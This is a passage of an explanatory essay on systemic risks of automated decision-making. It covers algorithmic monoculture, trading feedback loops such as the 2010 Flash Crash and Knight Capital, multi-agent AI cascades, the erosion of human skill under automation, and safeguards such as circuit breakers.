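In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the 2021 paper on the two firms, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. Their main reply is that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 90 firms each have one vacancy and there are 100 candidates, ten people will be unemployed whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A firm whose first choice has taken another job moves down its list, so a candidate who came second at one firm may be hired by another.

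This is a good objection to treating the 20,000 people in the five-employer example as permanently unemployed. If the employers have vacancies to fill, they will eventually hire some of the people they first ranked too low. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs and found that when all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose. Sending many applications also gave people less of an advantage, which helps those who have little time to apply.

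The reply is much less persuasive for decisions without a fixed number of places. An unemployment agency does not have a set number of fraud accusations to make, and if it wrongly refuses one claimant, it does not have to accept another instead. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, a person is more likely to find work when the firms use different algorithms. Benefit decisions, fraud checks and many loan decisions are much more like that situation than like filling a vacancy.

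They also argue that faults may be easier to find and remove in a single algorithm. With 90 algorithms, someone would have to work out how they interacted before knowing which to fix. The way Robodebt was repaired supports this, since the government could cancel every averaged debt at once, while Michigan had to review thousands of fraud cases individually.

Suppose five agencies each make 20,000 decisions a day, and a faulty program gets 2 per cent of its decisions wrong. If the agencies use separate programs and one is faulty for 90 days, it makes 36,000 wrong decisions. If they share one program and it is faulty for 90 days, it makes 180,000. But five separate programs have five chances to contain a fault, so if each is as likely to be faulty as the shared one, the expected number of wrong decisions is the same. If sharing also makes faults quicker to find and stop, it leads to fewer wrong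 decisions on average, although they come in larger batches.

Sharing a program could also delay the detection of errors. When one bank refuses a customer and four others accept him, the disagreement suggests that something may be wrong. If all five use the same program, they all refuse him, and he will probably conclude that the fault is his. Agencies that share a program may also be slow to act because each assumes that the supplier or another agency is watching for errors.

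An organisation can keep some of that disagreement by using a second method, human or automated, on a random subset of cases, as Creel and Hellman discuss. If a program refuses 30 per cent of one kind of claimant and officials working from the original documents refuse only 10 per cent, the agency has a reason to investigate before anyone appeals. The check is most useful if the officials have not seen the program's answer and the second method does not rely on the same data.

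## Automated systems reacting to one another

Programs can also go wrong together without sharing a model or data, because one may react to what another has done. Suppose a bank's program wrongly marks a customer as a bad risk and reports this to a credit agency. A second bank's program receives the mark and cuts his overdraft. The first bank's program treats the cut as new evidence against him and marks him down again. In feedback like this, one system's output becomes another's input and eventually returns to the first. This can happen even when both programs follow their rules correctly, and without anyone at either bank opening the customer's file.

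### How a small error grows

Feedback doesn't always make an error worse. What matters is whether each response is larger or smaller than the change that caused it. Suppose two trading programs are watching a share price:

1. A faulty order lowers the price by 1 cent.
2. Program A sees the fall and sells, which lowers the price by another 1.2 cents.
3. Program B sees the new fall and sells, which lowers the price by another 1.44 cents.
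4. Program A reacts to that fall, and the loop continues with larger numbers.

Each response here is 1.2 times as large as the last. If the programs were more cautious and each response were only 0.8 times as large as the last, the error would die out:

| Responses so far | Total fall at 0.8 times | Total fall at 1.2 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| 10 | 4.6 cents | 32 cents |
| 20 | 5 cents | $2.25 |
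| 40 | 5 cents | $88 |

If each response takes a tenth of a second, 40 of them take four seconds, about as long as the hurried officials in the benefits office had for one file. In a real market the price would usually stop falling much earlier, because a lower price attracts buyers.

When a fault repeats at a steady rate, stopping it in half the time halves the damage, but in a growing loop it prevents far more than half. Stopping these programs after two seconds instead of four would limit the fall to $2.25 instead of $88.

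Corrections based on delayed data can also create new errors. Suppose a program is meant to hold a price at $100, and the price has been $1 too high for several seconds. Every second, the program adjusts the price to offset the full error shown in its data. With current data, it removes the error in one step. If its data are two seconds old, it keeps correcting after the error is gone, and over the next eight seconds the error in dollars is 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4. After twelve seconds, the price is $7 too low. A person who intervenes using old information can also make the error larger.

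### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate the country's futures and share markets, investigated the crash and traced it almost second by second in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

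The trouble began with the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., outstanding offers to buy E-Minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it held. It set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, points out that this created a loop in which selling raised the volume and higher volume made the program sell faster.

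The program could not have kept this loop going alone. If it sold 100 contracts, it added 100 to the volume, which by itself would prompt it to sell only nine more. But if other traders resold those contracts until each had changed hands 12 times within a minute, the program would sell 108 more. The rule treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, when traders might be reselling the same few contracts to one another.

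High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell quickly and avoid large holdings, probably bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holding, and the E-Mini's price fell by roughly 3 per cent. Other traders bought the cheap contracts and simultaneously sold shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

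In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Offers to buy had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. Some buyers came back. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

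The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, more than twice as fast as before, while prices were rising. Its selling alone therefore can't explain the fall, which also depended on how few people were willing to buy. Still, it made a large difference. Between 2:32 and 2:45, longer-term investors sold over 80,000 contracts and bought only about 50,000. Without the program's 35,000, their sales and purchases would have roughly balanced, if everyone else had behaved the same way.

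The same company had made a sale of this size before, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

### When every firm's safeguard works

The crash had a second stage, which began as the E-Mini was recovering. Many trading firms' systems stopped, as they were programmed to do if prices moved too far, so that staff could work out what was happening. Staff had to consider whether the prices were a data error, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms left the market altogether. Some traded by hand, but they could follow only a few shares because the volume had risen almost tenfold.

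Each firm had good reason to stop trading, but each one that did left fewer offers to buy. Sell orders, including many that small investors had set to trigger automatically when a price fell, were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. A few shares sold for one cent and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 value. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled those trades after the market closed.

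Over 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were sold within 10 per cent of their earlier price, so the worst prices affected a small part of the market. The episode is still a warning against making automated systems safe one at a time. The exchange's pause stopped everyone in the E-Mini market from trading at the same time, while the firms' separate pauses removed buyers and left sellers in place. A human check that works well in one organisation can disrupt all the others if many organisations begin it at once.

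### The part played by fast traders

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May to examine what high-frequency traders did. They sorted accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. They classed accounts that traded often but kept their holdings small as intermediaries, and the most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. The 2014 version concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" by trading ahead of slower participants, who then had to accept a worse price.

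The intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could absorb only a small part of a sale of 75,000. Market makers, the slower intermediaries, changed how they traded as prices fell. The version that Kirilenko and colleagues published in 2017 puts most emphasis on the finding that the fast intermediaries' trading pattern, defined by how their holdings moved with prices from second to second, "did not change". An inspector who tested one of these programs that afternoon might have seen it behave exactly as it did on a normal day. The danger came from the unusual conditions in which many ordinary programs were running.

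The study supports the official account less strongly than it first appears to. Kirilenko and colleagues note that CFTC and SEC staff based part of that account on an early version of the same research, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The mutual fund's role is also disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its sell orders did.

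Regulators had an even harder time explaining a sudden swing in the market for American government debt on 15 October 2014. The official report found no "clear, single cause", according to *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, which describes such events as the result of complicated feedback among programs and people. That may well be right, but the same description could be applied to any event nobody has managed to explain. To show that feedback happened, investigators have to identify what each system reacted to and how strongly, as they at least partly did for the 2010 crash.

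### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Speed can turn a single firm's mistake into a disaster even without a feedback loop between firms. Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened, in findings the firm neither admitted nor denied.

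Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. An old SMARS function, unused since 2003, had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and did not check whether the old function still worked. In July 2012, it installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated the old function. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

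When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked properly. The eighth ran the old function, which no longer detected when it had finished. Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

Knight's failure affected other traders. In 37 of the shares, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent. But the eighth server would have kept sending orders even if no other firm had reacted, whereas the crash of 2010 depended on programs responding to one another. Knight's problem was closer to a lack of feedback inside the firm. One part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

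Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the damage. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The first email came 89 minutes before the market opened, and the disaster that followed lasted about half that long. Senior staff noticed the strange positions at the opening. The account holding those positions had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders.

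The technology team then searched for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, it removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made them run the old function too. Correcting a fast system before understanding it can spread the error in this way, and Knight had no written procedure for when staff should disconnect it. The firm later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, the SEC (2013) announced. The regulator had ordinary remedies in mind, such as having a second technician check an installation and comparing the orders that leave a system with those that enter it. Knight could have adopted these on its own, whereas most remedies for feedback between firms need other firms to agree.

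### Price swings too fast for people

Some price swings are far shorter than the Flash Crash. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) analysed market data to the millisecond and found many extreme price movements that lasted less than a second. They argued that markets behave in a fundamentally different way at this speed because people can no longer intervene and the programs react only to one another.

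In a University of Miami news release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson's explanation was that the programs are more likely to adopt the same behaviour and so form a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

Other researchers accept that the swings happen but dispute the cause. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), which answered an earlier version of the argument, attributes the swings to trading rules and the division of American share trading among many exchanges. The rules allow a trader to send an order that can be filled on one exchange even when others show better prices, provided the trader also sends orders to those exchanges. A large order of this kind can use up the offers on one exchange and move the price sharply without any other program reacting.

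In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the swings they studied. This is strong evidence against feedback as the usual explanation, though feedback could still explain the remaining cases. They also found that large orders, and therefore these swings, were more common during financial crises. Fewer than 40 per cent of the prices recovered completely within 100 trades after the swing.

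A person can't step in during a swing of a few milliseconds, whichever side is right about the cause, so these events support the narrower claim that some automated decisions are beyond human intervention. But how to prevent the swings depends on their cause. An exchange can limit the size of orders if one large order usually causes a swing, but if programs are setting one another off, it has to change how quickly or how strongly they react.

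### AI agents

Trading programs react to a few kinds of numbers, but AI agents built on language models can respond to almost anything another system writes or does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, describes an agent as repeating a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. When two agents share a workplace or a market, each may observe and respond to the other's last action, so their cycles can form a loop.

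Suppose a hospital's automated purchasing agent misreads a stock record and orders twice the usual amount of a drug. The supplier's agent detects a surge in demand and starts rationing. Agents at other hospitals detect the rationing and double their own orders, which the supplier's agent treats as proof of a shortage. Every purchase may be within the limits its hospital has set, and no manager sees more than one part of the pattern.

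Who can stop this depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on public networks with no central authority. A hospital that ran every agent could switch them all off, but the hospital in the example can switch off only its own, and may then run out of the drug while the others keep ordering. The framework sets out who is in a position to act on each risk it covers, and for some risks no one is.

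Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one of the dangers. Review capacity stays much the same from minute to minute, but agents can create work for one another. If each message leads the agent that receives it to send two more, one message becomes 1,023 after ten rounds. At ten seconds a round, that takes less than two minutes. A team with enough reviewers for a normal day would have a backlog before anyone had finished reading the first few messages, and asking the agents for explanations would add to it.

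Reading the messages afterwards would be slow too. If 1,000 agents sent 70 messages each, a person who spent ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would need more than 190 hours.

Volume alone doesn't make errors grow, however. An agent may notice that an order for twice the usual amount is odd and ask about it, which the mutual fund's selling program could not do. If enough agents question what they receive, a mistake will die out like the smaller responses in the share-price example. But the agents may share the weakness that caused the mistake, since different language models often choose the same wrong answer. Reid and colleagues also point out that errors early in a long plan compound over the later steps, and that current agents are sensitive to small changes in wording.

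An organisation's engineers could find out which of these effects is stronger in their own system by planting a known mistake in one agent's output and counting how many other agents act on it. If each misled agent misleads more than one other on average, the error will spread until something stops it. The engineers would have to repeat the test with more agents and heavier workloads, because a system that catches most mistakes with five agents may not do so with 500.

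### Accidental escalation in war

Johnson suggested in 2013 that his account of crowding programs might also apply to cyber-warfare. The wider argument is that the automated systems of two armed forces could escalate in response to each other. For example, one side's software might misclassify an exercise as preparation for an attack and raise the alert level. The other side's software then detects aircraft moving and raises its own alert, which seems to confirm the first warning. If each response is a little larger than the last, the two countries could approach war before their leaders understand why. Requiring human approval for each strike may not prevent this, because the officers on both sides would be seeing real and increasingly threatening movements.

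The comparison with markets understates the danger in some ways. No authority above rival states can halt both sides for five seconds, as an exchange can halt trading, and a missile strike can't be reversed, whereas trades can be cancelled after the market closes. The comparison overstates the danger in other ways. Ships and troops move far more slowly than share orders, which gives leaders time to telephone each other, though missiles and cyber-attacks leave less time. Governments also have strong reasons to respond to a threat with less than full force, whereas the selling program in 2010 sold regardless of price.

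War games can show how such a crisis might develop, but their results depend on the rules and on players who know that nobody will die. Wiener made a similar complaint about using games to train machines for nuclear war.

Real incidents support parts of the argument. In November 1979, American air defence computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked the radars and satellites and found that no missiles were coming. A false alarm can therefore cause military movements that the other side might see. But the incident involved only one side's computers, and people caught the error within minutes. The *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner illustrates a different danger, since by Kahn and colleagues' account the ship's system was right and the crew overruled it. Neither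 case involved two automated systems driving each other towards war, which is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

That step would also be hard to study. After the 2010 crash, investigators could obtain records of every E-Mini trade from all sides, but they still took almost five months to publish an explanation, which others later disputed. Rival armed forces do not show each other their software, so neither can test how the two systems would behave together. But each can limit its own system's responses. If one side's automatic response is never more than half as strong as the movement that triggered it, the exchange can grow only if the other side's responses are each more than twice as strong as the movement they answer.

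## How human skill declines once the machine decides

In 1979, American officers caught the false missile warning because they could check radar and satellite data for themselves. When an automated system works well, people have less reason to practise such checks and may get worse at them. Researchers use the term "deskilling" for the loss of an ability through lack of practice, whether in one person or across a profession.

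In a benefits office, the loss of skill might take a generation. A program takes over the claims, and officials who used to decide 36 a day now decide a few a month. They get slower to spot a wrong refusal because they no longer see enough ordinary cases to remember what one looks like. The agency sees little point in teaching newcomers to do what the program already does, so it trains fewer of them. Once the experienced officials have retired, nobody in the office can decide a claim unaided or tell whether the program has decided one well. The agency could interrupt this decline at any stage, for example by continuing to train newcomers. The evidence for the early stages is much better than for the later ones.

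### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of this process in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants that also draws on aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

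An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge pointed out that this fine control deteriorates without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over. Something has probably gone wrong by then, so the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

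Watching the machine is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

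Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The last irony she described was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. An agency that bought its software to cut staff costs is unlikely to have budgeted for that training.

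Bainbridge's argument applies most where people rarely have to step in. She accepted that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of experience. If a program settles the easy claims and passes each official 30 difficult ones a day, the officials may well become better at difficult claims. Newcomers are worse off, because they no longer have easy claims to learn on. Similarly, Bainbridge expected later generations of plant operators to lack the skills of the former manual operators who ran the automated plants of her day. She did not measure how quickly those skills fade, or how often their loss leads to an accident.

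### Pilots

Aviation is the usual example of deskilling, but researchers do not agree on which skills pilots lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites 2014 work by Casner and colleagues in which pilots who flew with automation kept most of their manual skill but had become worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A 2025 exchange of letters about deskilling in medicine cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has weakened manual flying too.

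For most automated decisions, the decline in diagnosis is the more relevant finding. A benefits official may have to work out from a few odd refusals that the program is misreading a form, but does not need a pilot's manual skill. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, which gives them a chance to find weaknesses before an emergency, but few benefits offices do anything similar.

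### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Hospitals therefore judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

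Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

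Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If AI caused the fall, in about six of every 100 examinations the doctors found no adenoma where they would have found one a few months earlier.

Other changes that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might be responsible. The detection rate also fell furthest at the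 two centres where it had been highest, which could happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. After the tool arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before, although the difference was not statistically significant. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI when they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already deteriorated.

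Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues play down other effects of time by arguing that people this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months. That is an equally good reason to doubt that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. They may have searched less carefully because they had got used to a machine pointing things out. Such a habit would also harm patients, but the doctors could probably correct it much faster than they could relearn a skill.

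A Norwegian trial followed doctors after the tool had gone. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues describe 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
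|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they had the tool, but showed no clear sign of having learned from it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any decline may be temporary. The trial could have missed a small loss, since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

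In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues said it offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions. Sánchez (2026) likewise concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

### Experiments with AI assistants

In an experiment, researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing at random who gets help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked people to solve fraction problems online, some with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

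In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who had never used it. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could meet that cutoff by copying answers from the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability before handing out the assistant. The scores were then 71 and 77 per cent, a smaller but still statistically significant gap.

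Most of the loss was among participants who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, though they had done about equally well on the first test.

The session lasted about 15 minutes and nobody was paid more for correct answers, so the result may reflect irritation at losing the assistant as much as any loss of ability. Liu and colleagues emphasise motivation, and in the first experiment people who had lost the AI skipped more problems.

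Other trials have had mixed results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several of them, including these:

| Participants and task | Later performance without AI, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 school students, maths, AI gave answers | 17% lower |
| The same trial, AI gave hints | No detectable loss |
| Software developers learning a new tool | 17% lower |
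| 120 people, surprise test after 45 days | 11 percentage points lower |
| 117 people writing essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| 211 people with access to an assistant | Higher by 0.27 standard deviations |

The gain in the last row would move an average person ahead of about 61 per cent of the comparison group, and most of it remained a week later. The trial of software developers had only 52 participants, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another null result, a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which assistance helped at the time but had no detectable effect on skill afterwards.

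The results may differ because people did different amounts of the thinking themselves. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that later performance was more closely related to how much people had kept reasoning independently than to how often they had asked for help. Fan considers this explanation plausible but unproven, because researchers have randomly assigned the kind of assistant people use but not how hard they think.

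Most of these experiments tested whether people could do a task, but a reviewer has to notice when a machine has done it badly. Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors (*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*). That could be automation bias rather than a loss of skill. To find out, a researcher would have to give the same people the same cases without the machine's answer.

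### Professions and institutions

A profession can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because people retire. Suppose 1,000 officials can decide claims unaided, 50 of them retire each year and the agency trains 50 replacements. If it cuts training to 10 a year, it will have 800 such officials after five years, 600 after ten and 200 after twenty. For the first few years the agency will save money and probably notice no difference. By the time it notices one, it may have too few experienced people to teach a large new intake.

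Fan reports that, in some early studies, companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff. This fits the example, but hiring doesn't measure skill. The companies might have cut junior jobs for other reasons, and the people they turned away might have learned the work elsewhere.

Fan argues that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across a population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but not of how well the users would do without help. Experiments measure that, but on about a thousand people at most. A study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform is one of the closest things to a large-scale measurement. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. They did better on unsupervised work and worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This is consistent with some students copying answers,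 although other things may have changed over the same period.

An institution can also forget why it has a rule. Suppose a benefits office has a rule against stopping payments over a single unanswered letter, because it once cut off several people who were in hospital. Programmers copy the rule into the software but not the reason. Fifteen years later, a new manager sees that the rule delays thousands of decisions and removes it. Knight Capital's losses in 2012 may have had a similar cause, since its engineers reused a switch connected to a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. An institution can preserve this knowledge more easily than a skill by writing it down, but somebody still has to read it before changing the rule.

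Researchers have measured these losses very unevenly:

| What declines | What they have measured | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| A person's ability | Test scores and doctors' detection rates | Minutes to about three years |
| A profession's ability | Junior hiring and students' results, as indirect signs | A few years |
| An institution's knowledge of its rules | Little or nothing | None |

Pedersen and colleagues discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline over three years, though the doctors may also have improved through experience.

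Claims about what automation will do to human judgement over decades are extrapolations. They could be too pessimistic if people recover a skill quickly when they need it, or too optimistic, because we can learn very little from studies of doctors with 28 years' experience about doctors who have used AI since their first day of training.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Most people can't shoe a horse or work out a square root by hand, and they are no worse off for it. In a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) compare medical AI with calculators and autopilots, and prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths can concentrate on seeing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter.

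There is good evidence that machines can save time without making the work worse. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44 per cent, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. AI can also help people learn. In another trial, which Fan reviews, 968 people practised empathetic conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation.

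Fan is less confident about the comparison with earlier technology. When machines took over simple mental work, schools could move on to teaching harder work. Students now hand over much of that harder work too. In a study of 574,740 student conversations with an AI assistant, students most often delegated creating and analysing.

Even a real loss of skill can be worth accepting. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate from 28 to 34 per cent but lowers her unaided rate to 22. Her patients are better off on average as long as the AI is available more than half the time. One comment in an expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that supplies journalists with scientific comment, included the argument "who cares if more cancer is identified" and the reply that a biased AI could make its own mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. The calculation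 assumes that the doctor knows when the AI has stopped working. If it starts to miss one kind of growth without any warning, she needs her own skill to notice.

Whether losing a skill is harmful depends on whether anyone still needs it to notice or repair the machine's failure. Van de Sande and colleagues accept a version of this, saying that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions do not preserve the abilities people need if automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly argue that people can intervene only if they understand when they need to act and have the power to do so.

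A letter wrongly refusing a benefit claim looks like any other refusal. The claimant may suspect a mistake, but only someone who knows how to decide the claim properly can confirm it. Some other errors can be detected without such skill. Anyone can check a square root by multiplying it by itself, and people who could never repair a lift can tell when it is broken.

A few officials can keep enough skill to check the program. At ten minutes a file, three of them could examine a random sample of about 100 decisions a day, which would be enough to notice many systematic errors. They would also stay in practice, provided they decided each case before looking at the program's answer. But if the agency had to switch the program off, the same three people could decide only 108 of the 100,000 claims that arrived each day. Deciding all the claims by hand while engineers repaired the program would take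 thousands of trained people who are seldom needed at other times.

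## Limits, checks and rights of appeal

An agency that can't keep thousands of trained people in reserve can still limit how much harm its program does before somebody notices a fault. Some safeguards stop the program or slow it down, and others help staff find its mistakes:

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A measured number passes a limit | All decisions, or all of one kind | The alarm is false, or the fault never moves the number |
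| Rate limit | The program reaches its quota | Further decisions until the next period | People wait in a queue |
| Staged release | The start of each new stage | A fault reaching everyone at once | Rare or slow faults don't appear in a small group |
| Delay before action | A decision that is hard to undo | The effect, for a set time | Nobody uses the time |
| Random audit | A regular schedule | Nothing, until somebody acts on the results | Reviewers miss the mistake, or correct only the files they read |
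| Seeded test errors | A regular schedule | Nothing directly, but they measure the reviewers | Planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones |
| Automated reviewer | Every decision | The decisions it flags | It makes the same mistakes as the program |
| Batch ownership | The end of each batch | The whole batch | The owner sees totals that look normal |

### Circuit breakers and the trading halts of March 2020

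A circuit breaker is an automatic rule that halts or slows a system when a measured number passes a limit. American stock exchanges adopted one for the whole market in 1988, after a crash in which the Dow Jones index of large companies fell by 22.6 per cent in a day. They have had trouble choosing the limit. According to IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, the breaker first halted trading in October 1997, when the Dow fell by 7.2 per cent, and the consensus afterwards was that the halt was needless. The exchanges raised the first limit to a fall of 10 per cent. In the Flash Crash of 2010 the Dow fell by 9.2 per cent, so the market-wide breaker did not halt trading.

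Today, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent halts trading until the next day.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market reached the 7 per cent limit four times. The exchanges and several trading firms reconstructed the events in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

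| Date | Halt began | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
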